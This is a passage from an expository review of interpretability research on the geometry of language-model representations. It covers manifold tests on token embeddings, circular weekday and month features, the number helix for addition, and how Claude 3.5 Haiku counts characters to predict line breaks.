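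The variation in local dimension is separate evidence against a single manifold. At smaller radii, the middle half of GPT-2's estimates ranges from 20 to 531, and the distribution has at least three peaks. On a poster about the work, Robinson and colleagues label one peak as numbers, months, weekdays and compass directions, another as single English words, and a third as mostly word fragments.

The individual estimates deserve some caution, though. Llemma's median of 4,096 equals the ambient dimension. At that slope, the count would go from one token to the entire vocabulary while the radius grew by only 0.25%. The estimate is probably this high because many neighbours lie at almost the same distance. *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* (Robinson, Dey and Kushner, 2025) describes the surroundings of almost every Llemma token as a sphere of definite radius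 combined with a stratified manifold, a space made of manifold pieces that can differ in dimension. This structure was less clear in other models.

### Which tokens fail

Robinson and colleagues report that the irregular tokens in GPT-2 can appear only at the beginning of a word, but their list marks only about two-thirds of them as word beginnings. They describe Pythia's irregular tokens as nearly all fragments or meaningless strings, but about half are whole words, such as "psychotic", "reasonable" and "chairman". Llemma and Mistral have a mixture of word beginnings and fragments. The paper does not compare each kind of token's share of the list with its share of the vocabulary, so it does not show that any kind is prone to failure.

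Robinson and colleagues favour the explanation that tokens fail the fiber bundle test because they have multiple meanings. If a word has two unrelated senses, its embedding may sit where two otherwise separate regions meet. Several of the failing tokens fit this idea. "Affect" and "monitor" can each be a noun or a verb, and the fragment "aunder" completes "launder", which can apply to clothes or money. But ambiguous words are common in English, and the list also includes "Malaysian" and "donor", which are less obviously ambiguous. Robinson and colleagues also say that failures are more frequent at larger radii, which they take as a sign of multiple meanings, but their table has 13 failures at smaller radii and 10 at larger ones.

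In a three-dimensional PCA projection of part of Mistral's embedding table, they identify possible cusps (sharp points) at "ember" and "P" and possible pinches, where the shape narrows to a point and widens again, at ":" and "ly". Projecting from 4,096 dimensions to three can create such shapes, so the picture is only suggestive.

Llemma and Mistral use the same set of tokens, but no word appears on both of their lists. Robinson and colleagues conclude that training affects each model's embeddings in a distinctive way. This is plausible, but lists made up mostly of false positives would also share few words.

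### Curvature or singularity

Even a reliable rejection could mean either that the token sits at a singularity or that the embeddings lie on a smooth manifold whose reach is smaller than the radii used in the test. Robinson and colleagues chose the maximum radius by inspecting the curves for a random sample of tokens, and they acknowledge that reach is hard to estimate from data. If the true reach is smaller than their estimate, any manifold that fits the points must have high curvature.

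The claim that token embeddings contain singularities depends on distinguishing a singularity from a very crumpled surface, which the test cannot do. A rejection also does not identify the kind of singularity. The distinction is unimportant for some purposes. Distances along a very crumpled surface are unstable, so a geodesic between two tokens may have little to do with their meanings in either case.

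### Whether irregularities reach the output

Robinson and colleagues argue that although a transformer combines each token with its context, later layers cannot smooth out an irregular embedding table at every context length. Their lemma holds that if X and X × Y are both manifolds, so is Y. If the token space is not a manifold, the spaces of sequences of two consecutive lengths therefore cannot both be manifolds, so if the singularities disappear at one length, they return at the next. The lemma does not hold in general. There are contrived exceptions, such as R. H. Bing's "dogbone space", which is not a manifold although its product with a line is one.

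A second theorem, which relies on a result in *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts*, gives conditions under which irregularities persist to the output. Suppose that the context window holds w tokens, that each embedding has ℓ numbers, and that some d-dimensional manifold contains the whole token space. A researcher collects m tokens of output. The conditions are

m > 2wd/ℓ and m ≤ w

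When both conditions hold, a generic transformer is a topological embedding of the space of input sequences into its output space, meaning that it is continuous, sends different inputs to different outputs, and has a continuous inverse. "Generic" means that exceptions are rare among all possible transformers, though a trained one could still be an exception. The factor of two prevents different inputs from reaching the same output. For example, two curves in a plane can cross so that no small nudge separates them, but in three dimensions a small nudge can.

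For Mistral, w and ℓ are both 4,096 and the median dimension at smaller radii is 48, so m must exceed 96. Pythia needs at least 217 tokens. Both numbers are well within the models' context windows. GPT-2 would need 1,038 tokens but has a window of 1,024, and Llemma would need 8,193 but has a window of 4,096, so neither meets the conditions. All four models meet them if d is the median dimension at larger radii.

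The median estimate is too low to use for d, because a manifold that contains every token needs at least as many dimensions as the highest-dimensional region of the embedding table, and half the tokens have estimates above the median. Mistral and Pythia still have a wide margin, since any d below 2,048 satisfies the conditions for some m, and three-quarters of their estimates are below 240. For GPT-2 and Llemma, the larger-radius figures leave out the fiber directions, so they cannot justify the claim.

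The theorem also does not show that irregular tokens make the network's answers unstable. A topological embedding preserves crossings, branches and changes of dimension, but it can smooth out a cusp. A singularity in the set of inputs does not make the network's response jump, because the network is a continuous function of its embeddings. Robinson and colleagues predict that prompts with irregular tokens will produce more variable responses than equivalent prompts without them, but they leave the experiments to future work.

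### One concept in context

The embedding table has one vector for each token, however often the token appears. A weekday therefore has only one or a few rows, depending on capitalization and spacing. Activation vectors also depend on the preceding text, so a researcher can record thousands for one concept and choose inputs that cover its range densely.

A set that is not a manifold can still contain a smooth curve for one concept. A figure of eight, for example, is not a manifold because of its crossing, but it is smooth elsewhere. Similarly, a vocabulary that mixes punctuation, names, numbers and word fragments can fail the test even if the vectors for a single quantity, such as a date, follow a smooth curve. The theorem about outputs doesn't rule this out either, because it concerns the space of all token sequences, and the inputs for one concept are only a small part of that space.

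Passing the test would also have told us little, since a smooth surface through the whole vocabulary need not arrange the dates in order. Answering the question requires data on the concept itself, such as activation vectors recorded in context. Robinson and colleagues note that their method works on any cloud of points, so one could apply it to these vectors. For a noisy curve, the slope should start high, where noise dominates, and fall to about 1 at larger radii. This pattern should appear only if the samples are dense along the curve. If a concept has just seven values, the vectors may form seven clusters. The count would then stay flat as the radius grew across the gap between clusters and jump when it reached the next one, even if a smooth loop passes through all seven.

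## Days and months as circles in activation space

Weekdays and months are the standard examples of concepts whose activation vectors form a loop. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found these loops while looking for exceptions to the strict linear hypothesis that each feature has one fixed direction, and reported them in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They studied GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, which are now old models, but later work on curved representations still starts from these circles.

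### Clustering the directions of a sparse autoencoder

Suppose the activation vectors for some concept lie on a circle. Two perpendicular directions span the circle's plane, but a sparse autoencoder would need both to reconstruct most points, and its training penalises using both at once. It does better with many directions spread around the circle, because a few near each point are then enough to reconstruct it. In a toy experiment by Engels and colleagues, an autoencoder with ten directions spread them around a single circle.

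Directions close together on a circle point almost the same way, so grouping an autoencoder's directions by angle should put those from one circle into the same cluster. Engels and colleagues sorted about 25,000 directions from layer 7 of GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters. They rebuilt the activation vectors from one cluster at a time, ran PCA on the results, and inspected the plots for about half the clusters by hand. One cluster showed the weekdays in order around a circle, another showed the months, and a third showed the years of the twentieth century.

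The circles usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component measures how strongly the feature is present, which also sets the radius of the circle, so the whole shape is closer to a cone. The same approach also found circles for weekdays and months in Mistral. Tokens for "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and tokens for "winter" fell between December and January.

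Engels and colleagues searched roughly 2,000 Mistral clusters and found no other clear cases. They could not tell whether such features are rare, whether they have more than two dimensions, or whether this kind of clustering misses them.

### A test for features that need two dimensions

Points that fill a plane may still come from two separate one-dimensional features. Place names, for example, have a latitude and a longitude, and a network could store each as its own direction. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into parts *a* and *b* in one of two ways:

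- The parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude are roughly like this.
- The points form two groups that do not overlap, one of which has fewer dimensions. This happens if each breed of dog has its own direction and only one breed is active at a time.

A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates depend on each other however the axes are rotated, and no straight line contains a large share of its points. For example, on a circle of radius 1, when the horizontal coordinate is near 1, the vertical coordinate must be near 0.

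Real data never satisfy such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. For independence, they try 1,000 rotations and record the lowest mutual information between the two coordinates, which measures how much knowing one coordinate reduces uncertainty about the other. For the second condition, they record the largest share of the points that lies within any one narrow band. An irreducible feature should have high mutual information at every rotation and few points in any such band.

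When Engels and colleagues combined the scores for GPT-2's 1,000 clusters, weekdays ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th. Another way of combining them put months 105th. The test helps narrow a search, but it does not single out the circles, and the researchers could not interpret some of the other high-scoring clusters. It is also purely statistical, so it cannot show whether the network uses a feature.

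### Replacing one day with another

To test whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 143 of 144 month questions and 29 of 49 weekday questions, while Mistral got 125 and 31 right. GPT-2 got only 10 and 8, about what guessing would give, even though its circles are clear, so a network can evidently have the circle without being able to do the arithmetic.

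In Mistral and Llama, Engels and colleagues intervened on the activation vector at the token for the starting day. They used a linear probe on the first five principal components to find the plane in which the days best fit a circle. They then moved the vector to a different day's position in that plane and set its components outside the plane to their averages over all prompts. If the circle contains the information needed to compute the answer, the answer should change to match the new day.

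In early layers, the intervention worked almost as well as replacing the entire vector with one from a prompt about the other day. At layer 8 of Mistral, the logit of the new answer was on average 2.58 higher than that of the original, which corresponds to odds of about 13 to 1 in favor of the new answer. The difference was 2.01 when the plane came from the autoencoder cluster instead of the probe.

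This shows that the plane holds the identity of the day. It is weaker evidence that the circular arrangement matters, because seven well-separated points in any order could also identify the days. Engels and colleagues also moved the vector to a grid of positions inside and outside the circle, most of which no real prompt produces. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle, which suggests that the later layers use the angle to identify the day and don't rely only on the seven usual points.

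### The number helix

The activation vectors for ordinary numbers also contain circles, even though the numbers themselves do not repeat in a cycle. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the integers from 0 to 360 and examined the residual stream after its first layer. They applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves, and found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. For the numbers 0 to 99, the first principal component also rose in nearly a straight line.

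They therefore modelled the vector for a number *a* as

C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

where C is a matrix fitted by regression. The list has nine entries, one for the straight part and two for each period. With only one period, the points would wind around a straight axis like a corkscrew, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the general shape a helix.

To test whether GPT-J uses this helix, they changed one number in an addition problem and then restored the original number's vector. Restoring the full vector raised the logit of the original answer by up to 8.34. Restoring only the helix raised it by up to 7.21, compared with 6.13 for the first nine principal components and 3.09 for a polynomial with nine terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. The principal components did better than the helix on three of five other tasks, including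 multiplication by 1.5, so the vectors probably contain further structure that matters for those tasks.

Numbers on the helix can be added by adding their angles. On the circle of period 10, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees, so 27 is at 252 degrees and 48 is at 288. These angles add up to 540 degrees, or 180 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of every number ending in 5. On the circle of period 100, the sum is at 270 degrees, the position of 75. Neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 3.6 degrees apart, so the shorter periods help separate 75 from 74 and 76.

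Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on tiny networks. In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the final token. The feed-forward updates of layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those of layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits. The main evidence is that a helix in a + b fits the final token's vector well. This strongly supports the claim that the vector represents the sum as a helix, but it is weaker evidence of how the network combines the two inputs.

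### Month questions answered with ordinary addition

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 into February. It does not go halfway around the circle of months, as a network that can add angles might.

The researchers found small subspaces of the residual stream that hold the result of each task, and copied their contents between prompts. When they copied the result of "6+8=" into a month question, the model answered February. When they copied from month questions into addition problems, the model output the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never a month. Month questions with the sums 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but copying from them produced different numbers, so the model had not yet reduced the sum to a month.

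The extra 100 is consistent with the helix, because the number circles in Llama have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and 14 and 114 have the same position on all of them. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't need to represent the hundreds digit in questions about months.

The addition depends largely on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's feed-forward neurons. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. These 28 include the neurons that matter for months and weekdays. The month circle is present at the token for the starting month, but the addition takes place at the final token, where a circle for the answer does not appear reliably until layers 22 to 25.

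These results are compatible with the interventions of Engels and colleagues, who changed the vector at the starting day's token. The circle at that token encodes an input to the calculation, and changing the input changes the answer whatever method the later layers use. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and questions that count forwards, and they did not work out how the model turns 14 into February.

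### Concepts as spaces with distances

If the network does not need the circle for arithmetic, its shape needs another explanation. Modell and colleagues start by defining a feature as a metric space, which is a set of values with a distance between every two of them. For dates, the distance is the number of days between them, counted the shorter way around the year. For years, it is the number of years between them.

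They assume a continuous one-to-one match between the values of a feature and the directions that represent them. This is enough to make the representation of a cyclic feature a closed loop, but the loop could have any amount of stretching and bending. A second hypothesis controls the stretching. For values z and z′ that are close together, it requires

cosine similarity = g(d(z, z′)²)

where d is the distance in the feature and g is a smooth function that decreases at zero. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it equals 1 when they point the same way.

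For two vectors of length one, the squared straight-line distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, g(d²). When the concept distance d is small, g(d²) is about 1 + g′(0)d², so the straight-line distance is about √(−2g′(0)) times d. Adding up many short steps gives the same ratio for the length of any path. Distances along the manifold therefore match distances in the concept up to a constant factor, so the correspondence is an isometry up to scale.

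To test this, Modell and colleagues compared path lengths through nearest neighbours with the distances in each proposed space. In vectors from an OpenAI text-embedding model, dates were close to isometric, with a correlation of 0.97, while colours, with hue as the distance, were only weakly consistent with isometry. In GPT-2 small, years were in the right order but failed the isometry test because recent years were too far apart.

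The years did fit, with a correlation of 0.99, after Modell and colleagues replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. This is a plausible account of how people write about the past, but Modell and colleagues chose the scale after the simpler one had failed, so it needs to be tested on models with other release dates. They also found that isometry usually appears only after projection onto a few dimensions.

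### Deriving the circle from word statistics

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the shapes to how often words occur near each other. Their theory concerns word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn one vector per word from these co-occurrences alone. The relevant quantity for words *i* and *j* is approximately

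M(i, j) = ln [P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))]

where P(i, j) is the probability of finding both words in the same stretch of text. It is zero if the words occur together exactly as often as chance predicts. With enough dimensions, the dot product of two words' vectors reproduces this quantity, at least approximately.

Karkada and colleagues then assume that M depends only on how far apart two words are in time, so April and May should co-occur about as strongly as September and October. They call this translation symmetry, and it holds well for months in Wikipedia.

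We can work out the consequences for seven days. Suppose, for illustration, that the similarity is 1 between a day and itself, 0.6 between neighbours, 0.2 at two days' distance and 0 at three. The row of the table for Monday is then

1, 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6

and each later row is the same list shifted by one place. A matrix with this pattern is called circulant. PCA depends on its eigenvectors, the lists of numbers that the matrix only rescales, and on its eigenvalues, the scaling factors.

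Take the list cos(θj) for the days j = 0 to 6, where θ = 2πk/7, so that the wave completes k cycles in a week. Multiplying by the row for day j adds up the wave's values on all seven days, weighted by similarity. Days at equal distances before and after j have equal weights, and

cos(θ(j + d)) + cos(θ(j − d)) = 2 cos(θd) cos(θj)

Every pair is thus a multiple of cos(θj), and so is the total. The wave is an eigenvector, with the eigenvalue

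λ = 1 + 1.2 cos(θ) + 0.4 cos(2θ)

The same argument works for sines, so each k from 1 to 3 gives two eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue. The constant list, with k = 0, disappears when PCA subtracts the average vector.

| Cycles per week | Eigenvalue | Share of variance for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.600 | removed by centring |
| 1 | 1.659 | 75.4% |
| 2 | 0.373 | 16.9% |
| 3 | 0.168 | 7.6% |

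The first two components are therefore a cosine and a sine that complete one cycle per week. Together they place the days evenly around a circle of radius 0.69 and account for about 75% of the variance. The next two components complete two cycles per week, so each day is 103 degrees on from the last, and joining the days in order draws a seven-pointed star. These faster waves would explain the weaving that Modell and colleagues saw outside the plane of the circle.

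For a sequence with two ends, such as historical years, Karkada and colleagues derive an open curve, also made of waves. Their predictions agreed well with both word embeddings and the internal activations of language models. The theory does not cover how a language model adjusts a word's vector to its context. In one example, the arrangement of the months became more circular from layer to layer when the prompt made clear that "May" was a month.

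The months form a circle even without direct evidence of which months go together. Karkada and colleagues deleted the entries for all pairs of months from the Wikipedia co-occurrence statistics, computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings, and still recovered the months in order, excluding the ambiguous word "May". Words such as "ski" and "beach" also vary with the season, so their co-occurrences with each month supply the missing information. A few highly seasonal words were enough, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

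This account explains why GPT-2 has circles that it cannot use for arithmetic, since their shape comes from the text, not the task. But it conflicts with Modell and colleagues' hypothesis at very small distances. Karkada and colleagues find that similarity falls roughly exponentially with separation d, so near zero it falls in proportion to d, not d². Vectors for dates four times closer together are then only half as far apart, and the measured length of the curve grows without limit with finer sampling. Projecting onto a few components removes the highest-frequency waves, which may be why Modell and colleagues found isometry only after projecting.

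### Arches and waves without a cycle

The derivation for seven days uses no facts about neural networks. PCA produces waves from any data in which similarity falls off smoothly with separation, and statisticians knew this long before language models. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, analysed the votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives in 2005. They measured how often each pair of members disagreed and compressed the larger distances with an exponential function. Multidimensional scaling, a relative of PCA that starts from a table of distances, then placed each party along a horseshoe.

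Their explanation assumes only that the politicians lie on a straight line from left to right. If every distance along the line is accurate, the method recovers the line. If only the short distances are accurate and all the long ones look alike, the line bends into an arch. Karkada and colleagues use the same exponential function to explain the curve for historical years, while the paper on politicians uses it to warn against misreading the arch. The similarities are real in both cases, but it would be a mistake to treat the bend as an additional fact about years or politicians.

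Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) raises the same concern about waves in neuroscience data. Dyer and Kording's commentary, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), explains that methods like PCA optimise particular statistical features of the data, which may not match the most intuitive reading of the resulting plot.

An arch can also look much like a circle. Suppose we keep the similarities from the weekday example but treat the week as a line, so that Monday and Sunday are six days apart and have a similarity of 0. The first two components still explain 69% of the variance. They place the days around most of a ring, with neighbours between 0.33 and 0.62 apart and a gap of 1.09 between Monday and Sunday. That gap could be easy to miss in noisy data with only seven points.

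### Checks on a plotted circle

A plot of weekdays in a circle shows that neighbouring days have similar vectors, including Sunday and Monday. Calendar order is unlikely to be an accident, because it is only one of 360 ways to arrange seven points around a circle, and one of about 20 million for twelve months. But the plot does not show that the network uses the angle in its calculations, or that a continuous curve connects the days.

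The most direct check for a cycle is to compare the two ends of the sequence in the full activation space. If the days form a cycle, Sunday and Monday should be about as similar as any other neighbours. The share of variance in the first two components doesn't distinguish a closed week from an open one well, since it was 75% for the closed week and 69% for the open one. It does help rule out unrelated points, because seven equally dissimilar vectors would have only a third of their variance in those components.

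Probes need a control with shuffled days, because a probe that reads five components has almost enough freedom to arrange seven days in any order. If the average vectors for the days vary independently in all five components, such a probe will on average explain five-sixths of the variation in a circle with the days shuffled. A good fit is therefore weak evidence unless the true order fits clearly better than shuffled ones. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix is harder to fit by chance, because it uses only nine functions for a hundred numbers, and it also passed a shuffling control. The autoencoder plane of Engels and colleagues is also less open to this objection because the clustering used no labels, although they chose by eye which components to plot.

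To test whether the curve is continuous, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases for times between the labelled points, such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and projected the resulting vectors onto the plane of the weekdays. The vectors for early times shifted towards the previous day, and those for late times shifted towards the next. Since the plane came from the weekday names alone, these shifts are better evidence for a continuous representation of time than the seven points themselves.

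## How Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line

The seven weekdays give too few points to show much of a curve's shape, but the number of characters in a line of text can take 150 or more values. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) traces this number through Claude 3.5 Haiku, from the layers that compute it to the prediction that depends on it. The researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the model and has not released its weights, so other groups have had to look for the same structure in open models.

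### The line-breaking task

Emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed maximum line width. Predicting where a line will break requires the number of characters already in the line, the line width, and the length of the next word. The input contains none of these directly, because each token reaches the network as an integer that does not depend on the token's length.

The main example is a text wrapped at 50 characters, whose last line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". That is 42 characters, which leaves 8. The next word, "aluminum", takes up 9 characters with the space before it, so the model should predict a line break. If the text instead describes element 50, the next word is "tin", which takes up 4 characters with the space and fits.

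Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line.

### From 150 averages to a curve

The character count at a token is the number of characters since the last line break, including the token's own. A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 (counting from 0) explains 98.5% of the variation in this count. The points could still lie on a curve, as in the quarter circle example.

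Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activation vectors of all tokens with the same character count, which gave one centroid for each count from 1 to 150. They ran PCA on the centroids and found that six components capture 95% of the variance. In the first three components the centroids follow a curve that resembles a helix, and in the next three a more complicated twist. The curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but bends through six dimensions.

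The centroids make the representation look more precise than it is for any one token. Gurnee and colleagues also trained 150 logistic probes, one for each count, and took the count whose probe responded most strongly as the model's estimate. The typical error was about 5 characters.

### Ten features along the curve

Gurnee and colleagues first noticed the model's character count through discrete features rather than PCA. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once, with 10 million features. Ten of these features respond smoothly to the character count, each over its own stretch of the line. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so both are active at a count of 50, and their relative strengths indicate where in the overlap the count falls.

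This arrangement resembles place cells, neurons in mice and other mammals that fire when the animal is in a particular place. The stretches get wider towards the end of the line, much as people and animals distinguish large numbers less precisely than small ones.

Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the activation vectors from the ten features alone and averaged them for each character count. The averages closely followed the original curve, with slight kinks near the feature directions. Ten features are enough to represent the curve's 150 points because two or three are active at a time and the rebuilt vector moves gradually from one feature direction to the next.

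The three dictionary sizes compared produced features that cover very similar stretches of the curve, even though a larger dictionary could in principle cut it into ever shorter pieces.

### Why the curve ripples

A straight line would be the simplest way to store a count, but if 150 points are evenly spaced along a ray from the origin, the last is 150 times as far out as the first. Transformers also rescale vectors to a standard length before each layer uses them, which removes most of the difference between points on a ray. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction instead would keep all the counts apart but take 150 dimensions. It would also make 41 and 42 as different as 41 and 142, although a small error in the count should have only a small effect.

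Gurnee and colleagues use a toy model to explain why the curve bends back and forth, as a compromise between separating positions and using few dimensions. In the model, 150 unit vectors represent positions around a circle, and each should be similar to its near neighbours and perpendicular to all the others. The table of similarities is circulant, like the one for weekdays, so its eigenvectors are again waves. Keeping only the five with the largest eigenvalues gives the five-dimensional approximation to the table with the least squared error.

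We can work out what this approximation does. The five eigenvectors are a constant list, a cosine and sine that complete one cycle, and a cosine and sine that complete two. If each position is similar to only a few neighbours, the five eigenvalues are nearly equal, and the similarity between two positions separated by an angle θ is close to

s(θ) = (1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5

This equals 1 at zero degrees, falls to 0 at 72 degrees and to −0.25 at about 104 degrees, then rises to 0.2 at 180 degrees. Gurnee and colleagues call this rebound "ringing", after the oscillation that follows a sharp peak in a filtered signal. The similarities between Haiku's centroids, between its probes and between its feature directions show the same pattern.

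The bends also make neighbouring counts easier to distinguish by increasing the distance between their vectors without changing the vectors' lengths. A small step θ moves a point on this five-dimensional curve by about 1.41θ, compared with θ on a flat circle of the same radius. Adding waves with three cycles raises the distance to 2θ but requires two more dimensions.

A second toy model produces a similar shape by simulation. It places 100 points on a sphere in six-dimensional space, where each point attracts its six nearest neighbours on either side and repels the rest. The points settle into a rippled curve, and the similarities between them show two rings. In three dimensions, they form a curve like the seam of a baseball, the same shape that Modell and colleagues found for colours, dates and years.

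Both models show that ripples are a good way for a network to produce this pattern of similarity in few dimensions. They do not show that this is why training produced the ripples. PCA produces waves from many kinds of data, so better evidence has to come from how later parts of the network use the curve.

### How attention heads build the count

Claude 3.5 Haiku computes the number of characters in a line from the lengths of individual tokens. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's input embeddings by token length, from 1 to 14 characters, the averages formed a rough circle with an extra oscillation. Attention heads in the first two layers turn these lengths into a running total. Gurnee and colleagues left the feed-forward updates out of their analysis because attention affects the count four times as much.

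An attention head cannot easily add up token lengths, because its output is a weighted average of vectors from the current and earlier positions. Three four-character tokens have the same average length as ten. The heads solve this problem by using the last line break as a marker. For the first few tokens of a line, a head puts nearly all its attention on the line break. After that, it spreads its attention over a limited number of recent tokens. The share of attention left on the line break thus indicates roughly how many tokens have passed.

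For example, one head in layer 0 attends only to the line break for about four tokens, then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens. Tokens average about four characters, so while the head attends only to the line break, its output corresponds to about 4 × 4 = 16 characters. If its range is eight tokens, the line must have at least twelve tokens once the line break is out of range, and the output then corresponds to about 48 characters. A smaller correction depends on whether the tokens in range are longer or shorter than average.

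A head of this kind can do little more than separate early positions from late ones, and its output moves along nearly a straight line. Adding the outputs of several heads that switch at different points produces the curve. If one head's output moves east early in the line and another's moves north later on, their sum moves east and then north. Five heads in layer 0 predict the character count with an R² of 0.93. Heads in layer 1 combine this estimate with the token lengths again, and eleven heads across both layers reach 0.97.

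A partly different set of heads appears to measure the width of earlier lines in a similar way and store the result at each line break. Gurnee and colleagues did not establish how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines into one estimate.

### Rotating the count against the line width

Haiku next has to compare the count at the current token with the width stored at an earlier line break. To compare two positions, an attention head multiplies the current token's vector by one matrix to get a query and the earlier token's vector by another to get a key. The dot product of the two determines how much attention the earlier token receives.

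With a circle, two such matrices can detect a fixed gap between two numbers. Suppose that the count i has the coordinates (cos ωi, sin ωi) and the width k has (cos ωk, sin ωk), where ω is the angle per character. If the query matrix rotates the count forward by an angle ωδ, the dot product is

cos(ω(i + δ − k))

This is largest when k − i = δ. With δ = 8, the head responds most strongly to a count of 42 in a 50-character line and equally strongly to a count of 72 in an 80-character line, so one head works at every width. If the character count and line width were each represented by a single number, the head could only multiply them, and their product would not peak at any particular gap.

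The extra dimensions make the peak sharper. On a single circle with a period of 150 characters, the score falls only from 1 to 0.88 when 20 characters remain instead of 8. If we average in two more circles, with periods of 75 and 50, the score falls to 0.49, and the three circles together take up six dimensions. These periods are illustrative, but they show why a rippled curve is more useful here than a flat loop.

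In Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this and named them boundary heads. They trained probes for the line width and compared them with the probes for the character count. In the residual stream, count and width probes matched best when their values were equal, but the cosine similarity of these pairs was only about 0.25. Applying a boundary head's query and key matrices raised the similarity to almost 1 and shifted the match, so that each count aligned with a slightly larger width. A random head from the same layer showed almost no such structure.

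This is the best evidence that the curve's shape matters to the computation. A matrix can slide a whole curve along itself for only some curves. It can do this for curves made of waves, by rotating each wave by the appropriate angle, but not for most equally bent curves. A set of waves also describes Haiku's curve well, explaining at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of PCA components.

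One boundary head is not enough, because it gives nearly the same output for some very different gaps, such as 5 and 17 characters remaining. Haiku has sets of about three boundary heads with different offsets. One head's output changes most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters remain, another's between 5 and 15, and another's between 10 and 20. Their outputs add up to a curve in two dimensions that keeps the different numbers of remaining characters well separated. After finding the first head, Gurnee and colleagues predicted the others, because a single head's output was too straight to form the curve.

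### Deciding whether the next word fits

The last step is to compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues took activation vectors from about 90% of the way through the network and averaged them for each number of characters remaining in the line, then for each length of the next token. The two sets of averages vary in nearly perpendicular directions and are only moderately curved.

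Representing the remaining space and the word length along perpendicular directions makes it easy for a linear readout to decide whether the word fits. Each combination of the two is a point on a plane, and a diagonal line separates the words that fit from those that are too long. If both quantities were added along one axis, 3 characters of space and a 10-character word would give the same sum as 10 characters of space and a 3-character word, so the readout couldn't distinguish the two cases.

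Gurnee and colleagues applied the boundary from the averages to real text. It had an AUC of 0.91, meaning that a token before a line break scored higher than a token elsewhere in 91% of random pairs. Some of the errors come from the method, which assumes Haiku expects the word that actually comes next.

The account of this step is incomplete. It covers only the most likely next word. When several words are possible, Haiku does not simply take the probability of all the words that would not fit and give it to the line break. Gurnee and colleagues also did not work out how Haiku handles words of more than one token.

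### Interventions on the count

To test whether Haiku uses the count subspace, Gurnee and colleagues zeroed the activations in it at one early layer. Prediction became much worse where the next token was a line break and changed little elsewhere, which rules out general damage to the network as the explanation.

They also changed the count directly in the "aluminum" prompt. For an activation vector a, they computed

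a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

where μ₄₂ is the centroid for the true count and μ_c is the centroid for another count c. They did this at three neighbouring early layers and at the last two tokens, where the token before "called" received a count six lower to keep the two consistent. Changing only the six dimensions of the count subspace was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. A similar substitution in the two dimensions for characters remaining also controlled the prediction.

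These experiments show that the subspaces hold the quantities Haiku uses, at least on this prompt. Like the weekday substitutions, they are weaker evidence on their own that the curve's shape matters. The evidence for the curve comes from combining them with the finding that the boundary heads use one rotation for all the counts.

### Inputs that mislead the counter

If heads count characters from the last line break, drawing their attention elsewhere should disrupt the count. Gurnee and colleagues looked for such cases in ordinary text and found that some counting heads also attend to the string "@@". In code diffs, this string marks a place where counting might reasonably restart.

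The researchers then inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to both the line break and the inserted string, and Haiku no longer favoured a line break as the next token. The string also misled Haiku when a prompt asked directly which of two lines was shorter. Haiku's answers were consistent with restarting the character count at "@@".

To check whether any odd insertion would have the same effect, the researchers tested 180 two-character strings. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately from its original 0.79, and a line break usually remained the top prediction. The few strings with large effects mostly came from code, such as ">>" and "}}". Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads also tended to lower the probability more. This result is persuasive because it tested a hypothesis about particular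 heads, but the correlation does not rule out that code symbols also affect the prediction in other ways.

### Character counts in open models

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) repeated part of the analysis on models with public weights. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model predicted the line breaks. They then fitted a linear probe for the character count at every layer and ran PCA on the centroids at the layer where the probe did best.

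| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
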